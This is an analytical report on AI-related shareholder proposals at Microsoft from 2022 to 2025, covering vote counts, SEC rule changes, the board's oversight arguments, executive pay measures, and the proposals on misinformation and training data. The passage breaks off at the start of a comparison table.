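# AI governance and AI shareholder proposals in Microsoft's proxy statements, 2019–2025

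## How Microsoft's shareholder votes work, and which AI proposals came to a vote

At Microsoft's annual meeting each December, shareholders elect the board of directors and vote on other business, including proposals from investors. In recent years, investors have asked for reports on how governments and armed forces use Microsoft's technology, on false information that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce, and on the data behind those systems. The board opposed every such request that came to a vote from 2022 to 2025, and none won a majority.

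Several weeks before its annual meeting, Microsoft publishes a proxy statement, which tells shareholders what they will vote on. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires listed companies to file one. It is called a proxy statement because most shareholders do not attend the meeting and instead authorize a proxy to cast their votes. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) describes the board and its committees, then executive pay, then the ten items up for a vote. Management proposed four (the election of 12 directors, an advisory vote on pay, the choice of auditor and a new stock plan) and shareholders proposed six. Each shareholder proposal appears with the filer's supporting statement and the board's reasons for opposing it.

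Under SEC Rule 14a-8, a shareholder can file a proposal with a fairly small stake in Microsoft. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2024), a voting guide for investors, lists the minimums as $2,000 of shares held for three years, $15,000 held for two years, or $25,000 held for one. If a filer qualifies, Microsoft must include the proposal in its proxy statement unless one of the rule's grounds for exclusion applies. For example, a company may exclude a proposal that arrives late, that state law does not allow, or that covers a subject shareholders have recently rejected by a wide margin. The company must give the SEC its reasons.

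These proposals are advisory. Rule 14a-8 has let shareholders file such proposals since 1942, according to *Investors Mobilize to Defend Rule 14a-8* (2026). Microsoft would not have to write a report even if a majority voted for it, but a board that ignores a majority risks annoying the shareholders who elect it. One earlier proposal did lead Microsoft to commission and publish a report on its sexual harassment and gender discrimination policies, according to GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety*. The investment firm behind that proposal, Arjuna Capital, later filed the 2023 proposal on AI misinformation.

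### Counting the votes, and who casts them

A proposal passes if it wins a majority of the votes cast. In its final results for the 2025 meeting, Microsoft (2025) leaves abstentions out of that sum, along with uninstructed shares, meaning shares that a broker holds for a client who has sent no voting instructions. Brokers may vote those shares on the choice of auditor but not on a shareholder proposal. Support is therefore the votes for, divided by the votes for plus the votes against. For the 2025 proposal on oversight of AI data:

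683,895,858 ÷ (683,895,858 + 4,435,809,588) = 13.36%

Holders of another 63.7 million shares abstained, and 1.14 billion shares had no voting instructions. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), the notice it filed with the SEC after the previous year's meeting, lists 7,434,436,393 shares entitled to vote. The same 683.9 million votes are about 9.2% of a total of that size.

Counting abstentions usually changes the support percentage very little. The difference was somewhat larger in 2024, when holders of 216.6 million shares abstained on a proposal about the sourcing of AI training data. Support was 36.19% by Microsoft's method and would have been about 34.7% with abstentions in the denominator.

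Each share carries one vote, and no founder or executive holds enough shares to decide a vote. Glass Lewis rounds insider ownership to 0.00%. The largest holders in November 2024 were three fund managers: Vanguard with 9.06%, BlackRock with 7.45% and State Street with 3.89%. Together they held 20.4% of the shares, but they may account for a larger portion of the votes counted because so many other shares go unvoted. If the three voted all their shares, they cast close to 30% of the votes counted on a typical 2024 proposal. A proposal that all three opposed would then need about 71% of the remaining votes to pass.

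Large investors hold shares in thousands of companies, and many buy advice from a proxy adviser, a firm that studies each ballot and recommends how to vote. Glass Lewis and ISS are the best known. Before the 2024 meeting, Glass Lewis held a call with Microsoft and, two days later, one with a filer. It then recommended voting for three of the six shareholder proposals, those on weapons development, AI misinformation and AI data sourcing. It advised against the other three, which asked for a report on data operations in countries with poor human rights records, a report on AI for oil and gas, and an assessment of investing in bitcoin.

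The votes did not follow Glass Lewis's advice closely. The data-sourcing proposal got the most votes, but the human rights proposal, which Glass Lewis opposed, came second with 32.03%, and the weapons proposal, which it supported, got only 15.26%. Many shareholders evidently followed another adviser or their own voting policies.

### The AI proposals from 2022 to 2026

How many of these proposals concern AI depends on how broadly the category is defined. GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business* counted three on the 2024 ballot. The table below also includes proposals on military and government customers and on the location of data operations, since much of the argument about Microsoft's AI concerns who uses it and where. The link to AI is weakest for data operations, where the request is about countries rather than any particular technology.

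A count of proposals with AI in their titles would miss both relevant proposals on the 2022 ballot. In Microsoft's (2022) meeting transcript, Lauren Compere of Boston Common Asset Management, the lead filer of the proposal on government use, complained that the company's responsible AI principles did not cover all of its military work. She pointed to a US Army contract for headsets with AI-powered vision. Harrington Investments filed the other relevant proposal, on products for the military. The remaining four shareholder proposals concerned diversity programs, hiring people with criminal records, retirement funds and tax.

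Compere also said that Boston Common had withdrawn a proposal in 2021, before it was clear that an independent human rights assessment commissioned by Microsoft would leave out military contracts. A list of votes omits proposals withdrawn in bargains like this one, so it understates how often investors press the company.

The table includes three of the nine shareholder proposals from 2023, five of the six from 2024 (all but the one on bitcoin), and all six from 2025. The 2025 proposal with the least obvious link to AI asked for an audit of Microsoft's European Security Program. The supporting text criticizes Microsoft for giving foreign bodies free use of its AI against cybercrime. It appears in *European Security Program Censorship Risk Audit at Microsoft corporation*, from the database of shareholder proposals kept by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network.

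The vote percentages come from Microsoft's *Current Report* (2022), its *Form 8-K* (2023), its 2024 filing and its 2025 results page. Those documents list the proposals' titles and vote counts but not who filed them. Moomoo's *Notice of exempt solicitation* (2024) identifies the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow as the filer of the 2024 oil and gas proposal. The National Legal and Policy Center's *The case to vote FOR Proposal 7 on the 2025 Proxy Ballot* (2025) argued for the proposal on AI data usage.

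| Year | Report or audit requested | Filer, where known | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Government use of Microsoft technology | Boston Common Asset Management, with Impact Investors | 20.43% |
| 2022 | Development of products for the military | Harrington Investments | 10.52% |
| 2023 | Risks of weapons development | — | 15.19% |
| 2023 | Data operations in human rights hotspots | — | 33.57% |
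| 2023 | AI misinformation and disinformation | Arjuna Capital and a co-filer | 21.16% |
| 2024 | Risks of weapons development | — | 15.26% |
| 2024 | Data operations in human rights hotspots | — | 32.03% |
| 2024 | AI and machine learning tools for oil and gas | As You Sow | 9.71% |
| 2024 | AI misinformation and disinformation | — | 18.67% |
| 2024 | AI data sourcing accountability | — | 36.19% |
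| 2025 | European Security Program censorship risk | — | 0.79% |
| 2025 | Risks of censorship in generative AI | — | 0.69% |
| 2025 | AI data usage oversight | National Legal and Policy Center (campaigned for it) | 13.36% |
| 2025 | Data operations in human rights hotspots | — | 27.48% |
| 2025 | Human rights due diligence | A group of 60 filers | 26.34% |
| 2025 | AI and machine learning tools for oil and gas | — | 8.75% |
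| 2026 | Human rights due diligence (Proposal 5) | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, with 55 other shareholders | Vote on December 8, 2026 |

Support fell for all three proposals on AI or data operations that came to a vote again under their earlier titles. Support for the proposal on weapons development barely changed.

### When a rejected proposal can return

A proposal that loses can still get enough support for its subject to come to a vote again. Rule 14a-8 lets a company refuse a proposal on substantially the same subject as one from the past five calendar years if the latest vote took place within the past three and support was below a set minimum. That minimum is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times. The SEC raised these minimums in 2020 from 3%, 6% and 10%.

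By that test, the two censorship proposals of 2025 failed, since each received less than 1%. The oil and gas proposal needed 15% on its second vote and received 8.75%, so Microsoft may exclude the subject through its 2028 meeting. The proposal on data operations in human rights hotspots needed 25% on its third vote and exceeded that by about two and a half points. Another drop as large as the one between 2024 and 2025 would leave it below 25%. The human rights due diligence proposal received 26.34%, which is above the highest threshold, so it meets the test even if it shares a subject with earlier proposals on government and military customers.

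It is unclear whether Microsoft may refuse another proposal on AI data. The 2025 proposal, on data usage, received 13.36%. If that was a new subject, the proposal needed only 5% and was well above it. If it was substantially the same subject as the 2024 proposal on data sourcing, this was a second vote, the bar was 15%, and Microsoft may refuse the next one. Both readings seem arguable from the titles. The weapons proposal raises a similar question. Its 15.26% in 2024 just cleared the bar for a second vote, but if the 2022 proposal on military products counts as the same subject, 2024 was the third vote and the result fell well short of the bar. The weapons proposal was not on the 2025 ballot, perhaps because of the thresholds or because nobody filed it again. The misinformation proposal was also missing in 2025, but the thresholds cannot explain that, since its 18.67% was enough for it to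 return.

### The proposals Microsoft left out in 2025

For decades, SEC staff gave an early opinion on disputes like these. A company that wanted to leave out a proposal would send the staff its reasons at least 80 days before filing its proxy statement and ask for a no-action letter, a nonbinding reply that says whether the staff would object. In October 2025, Microsoft left out a proposal without getting a no-action letter.

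The case involved John Chevedden, who files shareholder proposals at many companies. On August 1, Microsoft asked the SEC staff to agree that his proposal had come in too late. On October 1, a federal government shutdown stopped most of the SEC's work, and the staff announced that they would not answer such requests until it ended. On October 21, Microsoft withdrew its request and published a proxy statement without the proposal. Chevedden responded with a *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2025), a public memo to other shareholders headed *Sandra Peterson, Chair of the Microsoft Governance Committee, Deserves Your Against Vote*. He wrote that Microsoft had left out two proposals, including one for an independent board chair, while the SEC was still considering them, and that for decades companies had generally waited for the staff's answer.

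Chevedden was wrong about one of the two proposals. Microsoft's *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) reproduces a letter of September 30, the day before the government shutdown, in which SEC staff found some basis for excluding a proposal from another shareholder, Chris Mueller, who had not met the ownership requirement. The shutdown had kept that letter off the SEC's website. Microsoft did act alone in excluding Chevedden's own proposal. It said that it had no record of the earlier submission he claimed to have made, that he could not verify one, and that the staff had consistently sided with companies over late filings.

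Hutchinson and Ramonas noted in *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* that waiting for the SEC was a longstanding best practice, because the agency can take enforcement action against a company that wrongly omits a proposal. The law firm BCLP called the decision unusual but not unprecedented in *Shareholder proposal strategies during government shutdown or post-shutdown bottleneck*. Shareholders did not punish Peterson much. Her support fell from 98.14% in 2024 to 96.78% in 2025, and two other directors, Teri List and Charles Scharf, lost more support at the same meeting.

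### The SEC steps back

What Microsoft did because of the shutdown soon became ordinary procedure. On November 17, 2025, the SEC's staff announced that they would stop answering most requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the season ending September 30, 2026. According to Antweil's *SEC to defer to companies excluding most Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposals*, the agency cited limited resources and the large body of existing guidance. Ballotpedia's *SEC makes shareholder proposal no-action pause permanent* (2026) reports that the staff made the change permanent on August 14, 2026. They also ended the remaining exceptions, including the one for proposals that state law might forbid, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* by Keel, May and colleagues (2026). So if Microsoft now decides that AI data usage and AI data sourcing are one subject, a filer who disagrees can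 no longer count on a staff opinion and may have to sue.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins thinks the staff's role was unnecessary. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, he said companies had excluded proposals at about the same rate as before and shareholders had brought only six lawsuits over exclusions. Those figures cover a single season, and the small number of lawsuits is weak evidence that the exclusions were fair, because a shareholder with $2,000 of stock has to pay for a lawyer to challenge one.

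The SEC now wants to rescind Rule 14a-8 altogether. It sent the White House a plan to do so in August 2026, ESG Dive reported, and had published the proposal by late September. Rescission would end the federal duty to print shareholder proposals and, as Ballotpedia explains, leave disputes to the state where each company is incorporated, which for Microsoft is Washington. State treasurers and investor groups had already organized against weakening the rule in July, arguing that losing the process would remove an early warning system and shift power to management. Until the SEC adopts the rescission, the ownership conditions and resubmission thresholds still apply.

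Microsoft's shareholders have some protection whatever the SEC decides, because the company agreed to keep shareholder proposal rights in place through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center that asked Microsoft to preserve access to the ballot (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*).

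Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) page lists the next meeting for December 8, 2026. The ballot again includes the human rights due diligence proposal, which asks Microsoft to assess whether its safeguards stop customers, including military ones, from misusing its AI and cloud services. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) puts the filers' combined holdings at more than $300 million, up from $80 million a year earlier. Microsoft is worth over $3 trillion, so the filers hold only about 0.01% of its shares, and nearly all of the proposal's support has to come from other investors.

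## The board's case: existing oversight and reporting are enough

The board asks shareholders to vote against these proposals for much the same reasons each time. It argues that directors already oversee AI, the company already reports on it, outsiders check the company's work, and new laws will require more disclosure, so another report would be redundant.

### Who oversees AI

In its 2025 proxy statement, Microsoft divides oversight of AI between the full board and one of its four standing committees. The full board oversees AI strategy risk and discusses AI investments, partnerships and capital needs with management. The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee assists the board on AI governance and regulation. It also guides the company's policies on responsible AI, Microsoft's term for building and using AI according to six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy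 and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Managers regularly update the committee on whether Microsoft can follow these principles while satisfying customers and regulators. The committee also oversees how Microsoft handles misuse of its services.

Some decisions, such as whether to sell AI to an army, involve both strategy and responsible use. The committee reports to the full board, which can consider the two together.

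Penny Pritzker chaired the committee in 2025, and its other members were Reid Hoffman, Catherine MacGregor, John Stanton and Emma Walmsley. All five were independent directors, and the committee could hire its own lawyers and advisers. It met four times in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Responsible AI was one of ten subjects on its list, along with climate change, antitrust, privacy, national security, trade, digital safety, accessibility, human rights and responsible sourcing. It also reviewed lobbying and political spending. Microsoft doesn't say how much time the committee spent on AI, but with four meetings to cover all these subjects, it may not have been much. By contrast, the full board oversees cybersecurity directly and schedules a review of it at least every quarter.

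Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) shows that the committee had the same name and the same five members a year earlier. The directors' opening letter changed more. In 2024 they welcomed the company's work to ensure that AI "is guided by the values of transparency, accountability, fairness" and the other principles, and pointed to the first Responsible AI Transparency Report. In 2025 they praised Microsoft's leadership in AI, called AI central to its long-term strategy, and mentioned responsible AI only in a list of topics the company reports on. This is a change of emphasis in a one-page letter, and the 2025 statement restates the commitment to responsible AI a few pages later.

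According to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, the committee will lose Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, when he leaves the board in December 2026, and Hugh Johnston, who chairs the audit committee, will leave the board the same month.

### The argument against another report

The board called the requested report or audit unnecessary in its replies to five of the six shareholder proposals in 2025. It wrote that the audit requested in the proposal on the European Security Program would overlap with existing reporting on freedom of expression. It cited Microsoft's existing safeguards and reports in response to the proposal on censorship by generative AI, and the disclosure rules of the European Union's AI Act in response to the one on AI data. For the proposals on data centers and on human rights due diligence (Microsoft's process for finding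 and preventing harm to people's rights), it cited both the company's own disclosures and outside reviews.

The board answered the oil and gas proposal differently. It argued that the report would fall outside established standards, which do not require a company to disclose the emissions that its customers produce with its technology. It added that Microsoft already discloses material financial risks and should not single out one narrow group of customers. This is a weaker claim than saying the report would be redundant, because the board conceded that the information is not public and argued that Microsoft has no duty to publish it.

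The redundancy argument is most persuasive where a law requires the disclosure. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Microsoft expected California to require similar reporting from January 2026. The board could have pressed this point harder, because a legal template lets investors compare developers and a regulator can act if a company leaves something out. Microsoft would write a shareholder report itself, decide what was confidential, and face no outside review unless it commissioned one. But these laws cover training data, so shareholders would not learn from the required disclosures whether an army had misused Microsoft's cloud or whether a chatbot was biased against a religion.

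The board also argues that oversight is a continuing process that a single report cannot capture. Microsoft says it updates its human rights assessments as conditions change and uses the findings in product design, contracts and decisions about entering new markets. Directors can see confidential material that any public report would omit, so they may well know more than shareholders would after reading one. However, shareholders cannot check how well the directors use what they see.

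Microsoft also talks to investors directly. In fiscal 2025 it discussed environmental, social and governance topics with holders of about half its shares, and it approached holders of more than 35% about AI training data and related laws. These conversations probably satisfy some large funds that might otherwise vote for a report, but they do less for small shareholders, who were probably not included.

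In its reply to the proposal on data centers in countries with poor human rights records, Microsoft says it has significantly expanded its explanations each year that filers have brought the proposal back. If so, this weakens the board's case, because some of the disclosure that the board says makes the proposal unnecessary exists because shareholders kept filing it.

A larger difficulty is that several filers asked whether Microsoft's safeguards work, and a long list of publications does not show whether they do. The human rights due diligence proposal explicitly asks for an assessment of effectiveness. The board replies that independent third parties already evaluate this, so its case depends heavily on what those third parties examine. There is some reason for doubt, since a review of Israeli military use found violations only after press reports, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice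 say an earlier review had missed the problem.

### The Global Network Initiative assessments

The outside check the board cites most often comes from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Microsoft helped found the alliance, which launched in October 2008 and whose members commit to principles on freedom of expression and privacy. The board relied on this check in four of its six replies in 2025 (all but those on AI data and on oil and gas) and twice described it as an external audit "of the sort called for in this proposal".

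According to Microsoft, independent assessors accredited by the Initiative read internal company documents and interview employees. They then send a confidential report to the Initiative's accountability committee and board, whose members come from inside and outside the industry. The committee and board decide whether the company is trying in good faith to follow the Initiative's principles and is getting better at it. By October 2025, Microsoft had completed four assessments and was partway through a fifth.

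This gives outsiders access that shareholders do not have. An assessor who can question employees may find problems that the company's own public report would leave out. Critics of technology companies also take part in the judgment. It is less clear how much of the assessment reaches investors. Microsoft says both that the assessment reports are confidential and that the Initiative publishes them on its website. Presumably the full reports stay private and the public gets a shorter version.

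The standard is fairly lenient for the board's purpose, because a company can make good-faith efforts, improve steadily and still sell a product that a customer uses to harm people. The assessments are also infrequent, with four in 17 years, while Microsoft's AI products change several times a year. Microsoft mentions AI only in connection with the fifth assessment, which includes its consumer AI, so shareholders voting in December 2025 had no completed assessment that the board had described as covering AI. The board does not mention business products such as Azure, the cloud service through which companies, governments and armies use Microsoft's AI.

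How well the assessments answer a proposal depends on the right at stake. They answer the data center proposal best, because its main concern is that a government such as Saudi Arabia's could demand user data or suppress speech. They partly answer the proposal on AI censorship, which concerns expression and consumer products, although its filer asked specifically about bias against religious and political views. They answer the proposal on human rights due diligence poorly. It asks about mass surveillance, which is a matter of privacy, but also about violations of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The Initiative's two subjects do not cover wartime conduct such as airstrikes.

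For AI, a better answer may be the human rights impact assessment of generative AI that Microsoft commissioned from independent experts in 2024, alongside a company-wide assessment. Such assessments identify how a product or business could harm people's rights. This one covers the technology the filers are worried about and is not limited to expression and privacy. Microsoft promised to publish an executive summary in December 2025, the month of the vote. A summary of a company-commissioned study is weaker evidence than a full independent report, but it is closer to what the filers requested than anything the Initiative does.

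### What the chief executive is paid for

The board says responsible AI matters to Microsoft. Executive pay gives some indication of how much it matters compared with other goals, because the directors have to assign each goal a weight.

For fiscal 2025, chief executive Satya Nadella had a target of $60 million: a salary of $2.5 million, a cash bonus of $7.5 million and a performance stock award of $50 million, which pays out in shares depending on results. Financial results decided 70% of the bonus. Revenue came in slightly under target and earned a score of 95.81%, operating income beat its target and earned 138.18%, and the average was 117.00%. The independent directors decided the other 30% by judging Nadella's work in three equally weighted categories. They gave him 140% for Security, 160% for Product, Customers & Stakeholders, and 155% for Culture, an average of 151.67%. The bonus was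 therefore:

70% × 117.00% + 30% × 151.67% = 127.40%

127.40% × $7,500,000 = $9,555,000

The directors mention responsible AI once in their reasons, in one of six remarks under Culture. They credit Nadella with leadership on AI policy, including "the promotion of responsible AI innovation and diffusion". Diffusion means getting more people to use the technology, so even this remark is partly about growth. The rest of the category includes company culture, relations with Europe, sustainability and compliance. Culture was worth $750,000 at target, or 1.25% of Nadella's target pay, and responsible AI was a small part of that. If the directors had scored the whole category at zero, he would have received about $1.16 million less.

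The compensation committee credited Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, with sponsoring efforts to strengthen responsible AI practices and with progress across the engineering groups. Operational results determined half of his bonus, compared with 30% of Nadella's, but the committee did not give responsible AI a separate weight for him either.

The stock award is far larger, and its business measures are all based on revenue growth. In fiscal 2025, Azure and other cloud services counted for 35%, the rest of Microsoft's cloud business for 35%, consumer services for 15%, and Xbox content and services for 15%. The Azure figure includes customers' fees for using AI, so selling more AI directly raises Nadella's pay. The measures were more varied in fiscal 2023, when 60% of the weight was on product use, measured by cloud subscribers, Teams users, active Windows devices and LinkedIn sessions.

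After three years, Microsoft adjusts the award based on how its total shareholder return (the change in share price plus dividends) ranks within the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Ranking in the bottom fifth cuts the award by a quarter, and ranking in the top fifth raises it by half. Safety can affect the award indirectly, since a serious AI accident might hurt sales or the share price, but a harm to outsiders that costs Microsoft little would not affect the award.

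In the board's defense, the compensation committee can reduce executive payouts at its discretion. It may also recover incentive pay from an executive who committed, knew of or was willfully blind to a significant legal or compliance violation. A yearly review found that the company's pay practices did not create risks likely to do it material harm. Tying pay to responsible AI would also be difficult because performance is hard to measure, and a bonus based on the number of reported incidents could discourage people from reporting them. This objection is less convincing now that Microsoft has begun tying executive pay to security.

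### Why security became a separate category

Nadella's bonus for fiscal 2024 was $5.2 million, about 69% of target. He had asked for a smaller bonus to take personal responsibility for security after hackers broke into Microsoft's systems. Chief financial officer Amy Hood received about 146% of her target the same year, so weak company results cannot explain the difference. For fiscal 2025, the committee merged its products and strategy category with its customers and stakeholders category and added one for Security. It said it wanted to emphasize that senior leaders' contributions to cybersecurity were critical.

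The new category had its own indicators, including faster automated responses to threats and better identification of cyber risks. To justify Nadella's 140%, the directors cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's program to improve its security. They could assess responsible AI in much the same way, with a list of indicators and a judgment at the end of the year. The money involved would be small, since Security was also worth only $750,000 to Nadella at target, but the directors would have to explain publicly each year how well he had done.

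### Shareholders' votes on pay

Shareholders approve executive pay in a yearly advisory ballot, the say-on-pay vote. At the 2024 meeting, according to Microsoft, support was over 91%, so fewer than one vote in ten went against the package. Nadella's reported pay doubled between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025:

| Fiscal year | Bonus | Stock awards, as reported | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $6.4 million | $39.2 million | $48.5 million |
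| 2024 | $5.2 million | $71.2 million | $79.1 million |
| 2025 | $9.6 million | $84.2 million | $96.5 million |

The committee says the target for Nadella's stock award has been $50 million since fiscal 2022 and the reported figure is higher solely because of accounting rules. Those rules require Microsoft to value parts of several years' awards together, using an estimate that rises with the share price. But the gains are not only an accounting effect, because the fiscal 2023 award paid out 161.52% of its target number of shares and the shares had also risen in value.

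The committee also says that many shareholders want Nadella's pay to encourage him to stay, and that the package is stricter than usual because he gets no stock just for staying in the job. It points out that Microsoft is much larger than most of the companies it uses for pay comparisons.

High support for the executive pay package is weak evidence that shareholders are content with how little responsible AI counts in it. They get one vote on the pay of all five top executives, so they cannot approve the amount while objecting to one of the measures used to set it. None of the six shareholder proposals in 2025 asked the board to tie pay to responsible AI.

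## Proposals on what Microsoft's AI says and what it is trained on

The first shareholder proposal on generative AI at Microsoft was about false information. Later proposals were about where the company gets its training data and whether its chatbots suppress religious or political views. The board responded similarly to all of them, but shareholder support ranged from 36% to under 1%.

### Misinformation

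Arjuna Capital filed the proposal in 2023 on behalf of Krist Novoselic, Nirvana's bassist. According to Arjuna Capital's *Microsoft Investors Weigh in on Generative Artificial Intelligence’s Mis- and Disinformation Problem*, Arjuna worked with Open MIC, a nonprofit that runs shareholder campaigns at technology companies. The co-filers were the advocacy group Ekō, the fund manager Azzad and two foundations. The filers asked the board for a yearly report on Microsoft's role in producing or spreading misinformation (false information) and disinformation (false information spread on purpose) through AI. The board was to assess the risks to Microsoft's business and to public welfare, describe any planned remedies, and evaluate how well they worked.

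Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in February 2023, and within days users caught it making things up. In their proposal, in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2023* (2023), the filers quoted Microsoft's own warning that Bing "will sometimes misrepresent the information it finds". They also cited Guardian articles that ChatGPT had invented, and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was worried about large-scale disinformation. They referred to "Microsoft's ChatGPT", although ChatGPT is OpenAI's product.

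Their financial argument was largely about the risk of lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects US websites from liability for what other people post on them, but it may not cover a chatbot's answers, because those are the company's own product. Glass Lewis cited the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thought a company could be liable if it knew its system was generating a specific libel and did nothing. On that view, how Microsoft handles complaints affects its legal exposure, which gives shareholders a financial reason to ask about it.

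The board replied that Microsoft already reported on disinformation under codes of practice in the European Union and Australia, and had promised the US government a yearly report on AI governance. The board also responded to a complaint that Microsoft had eliminated its AI ethics and society team. It wrote that some members had moved to other teams and that closing the rest of the team affected seven people. Nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

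Much of the board's reply was about foreign propaganda, which is only part of what the filers had raised. The board described Microsoft's purchase of Miburo, a firm that detects foreign influence campaigns, and the company's work to protect elections. In its 2024 reply to the same proposal, it listed four "information integrity" principles, three of which concern foreign influence. A chatbot can invent a court case or a crime without a foreign government's involvement. For that problem, the board offered its general AI principles and papers on individual products, which are relevant but contain less about results.

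At the 2023 meeting, Novoselic accused Microsoft of releasing its AI "without the appropriate guardrails", GeekWire reported. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered that each application had its own safety architecture and that the public also wanted a legal framework that held every business to common standards. The proposal received 21.16% of the vote.

### The first Responsible AI Transparency Report

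Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after the vote. It had promised the report to the US government in July 2023, and in October it told investors that the report would cover misinformation and come out before June 2024, so the vote does not explain why or when Microsoft published it. Arjuna's campaign may have influenced the contents, since Microsoft later wrote that one section "specifically focused on many of the issues raised in this proposal".

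In the report, Microsoft explained how it looks for, measures and tries to reduce risks in its AI products. Open MIC thought the best part was a test of Microsoft Designer, an app that generates images. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, found that the app produced harmful content in 12% of test scenarios. After Microsoft changed the safety settings, the figure fell to 3.6%.

Open MIC complained that the rest of the report had too few numbers of this kind. Microsoft wrote that employees had flagged more than 300 potentially harmful uses of its products in 2023, but it did not say how many of those concerns its leaders had upheld. It mentioned 30 responsible AI tools without describing them. It also explained its process for dealing with jailbreaks, in which users get around a system's safeguards, without disclosing how often they succeed. Open MIC reasoned that if Microsoft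 follows this process, it must have the data.

This objection seems fair, because the Designer test covered images from one app, while the original proposal was mainly about chatbots. Glass Lewis described a study in which Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, put 400 election questions in ten languages to Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and two versions of ChatGPT. None gave reliably trustworthy answers. If a nonprofit could run such a test, Microsoft could have published one of its own.

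Microsoft had promised to publish the report every year, and it cited a 2025 edition in that year's proxy statement. It told shareholders that this edition covered product-level safeguards, third-party assessments and continuing improvements. Microsoft gave them no results, though it had quoted the Designer figures a year earlier. It therefore did little in the 2025 statement to answer Open MIC's objection.

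### The second misinformation vote

Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō filed the proposal again in July 2024, arguing that the new report did not answer many of their questions. By then they could cite more incidents, including disturbing replies from Copilot. In March a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, had warned publicly that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures. He wrote to the board and asked its public policy committee to look into decisions by management and the legal department. He also wanted an independent review of how Microsoft handles reports of AI incidents. Microsoft acknowledged his concerns and kept the product on the market.

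The board called the requested report "duplicative". It could cite more existing work than in 2023: the transparency report, six-monthly reports with detailed figures under the European code, and an agreement among technology companies to combat deceptive AI in the 2024 elections. Microsoft had also begun attaching to Designer images a cryptographic record of which AI system made them and when.

Glass Lewis recommended voting for the proposal. It usually defers to directors because it thinks they know more than shareholders, but here it thought investors would benefit from a discussion of how well Microsoft's policies worked. Support still fell to 18.67%, perhaps because the transparency report had satisfied some of the previous year's supporters.

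Similar proposals received much more support from independent shareholders at Meta (53.6%) and Alphabet (45.7%) in 2024, according to Open MIC. Those figures exclude insiders, who hold extra voting power at both companies. Microsoft's 21.16% is still comparable because its insiders own almost none of its stock. Investors in Meta and Alphabet were probably more receptive because both companies run large social media or video platforms with a long history of problems with false content.

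### Training data

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative nonprofit, asked in 2024 for a report on "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing and training Microsoft's AI. Its proposal closely resembled Arjuna's, and also called for a yearly assessment of risks to the business and to public welfare, the steps Microsoft was taking, and how the company measured their effectiveness.

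The proposal and National Legal and Policy Center's *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot* (2024) argued that AI developers need enormous amounts of data and may take personal information or copyrighted work without permission. The argument relied heavily on allegations against OpenAI, whose models Microsoft uses. One lawsuit accused OpenAI of scraping private conversations, medical data and information about children from the web. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement.

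The Times sought billions of dollars and the destruction of models and training data containing its work. Eight other US newspapers had also sued Microsoft and OpenAI over copyright, and groups of authors had sued OpenAI, according to Glass Lewis. European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $9.8 billion for Microsoft in fiscal 2024. The group also saw privacy as an opportunity, citing Apple as a company that wins customers by protecting theirs.

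Some of the group's other evidence had less to do with where Microsoft's training data came from. Recall, a Windows feature, takes screenshots of what a user does and makes them searchable. That raises serious privacy questions, but the group did not show that Microsoft trained models on the screenshots. It also objected that a former director of the National Security Agency sat on OpenAI's board, and speculated that the government might use its contracts with Microsoft to gain influence over AI.

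The board answered by listing the types of data Microsoft uses:

- public data, mostly from standard datasets and web crawls
- material it obtains through deals with publishers and other copyright owners
- data from some of its consumer services, such as Bing searches
- synthetic data, which other AI models generate
- feedback from people who train and test the models

Microsoft wrote that it does not collect training data from pages behind paywalls or logins, sites on a US government list of piracy markets, or sites that have opted out with a recognized web tag. Consumers can keep their Copilot chats out of training, and Microsoft does not train on the chats of commercial customers.

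This reply is more specific than the one on misinformation, and it deals fairly well with business customers' fears about their own data. It is weaker on personal information, because none of the listed exclusions would keep out a person's details that appear on an ordinary public page. The opt-out also requires website owners to act, and a writer whose article someone has copied to another site has no control over that site's tags. The board did not explain how Microsoft measures whether its rules work, although the group had asked.

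The board said that OpenAI was a separate organization with its own data practices and referred shareholders to an OpenAI blog post. The board was right about who collects the data, but Microsoft's shareholders still face the risk because Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models and is a defendant in the Times lawsuit.

### Why support fell from 36% to 13%

The proposal received 36.19% of the vote in 2024, the highest support for any AI proposal at Microsoft from 2022 to 2025. The group filed again in 2025 under a new title, and that proposal received 13.36%. The following table compares the two years.

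| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
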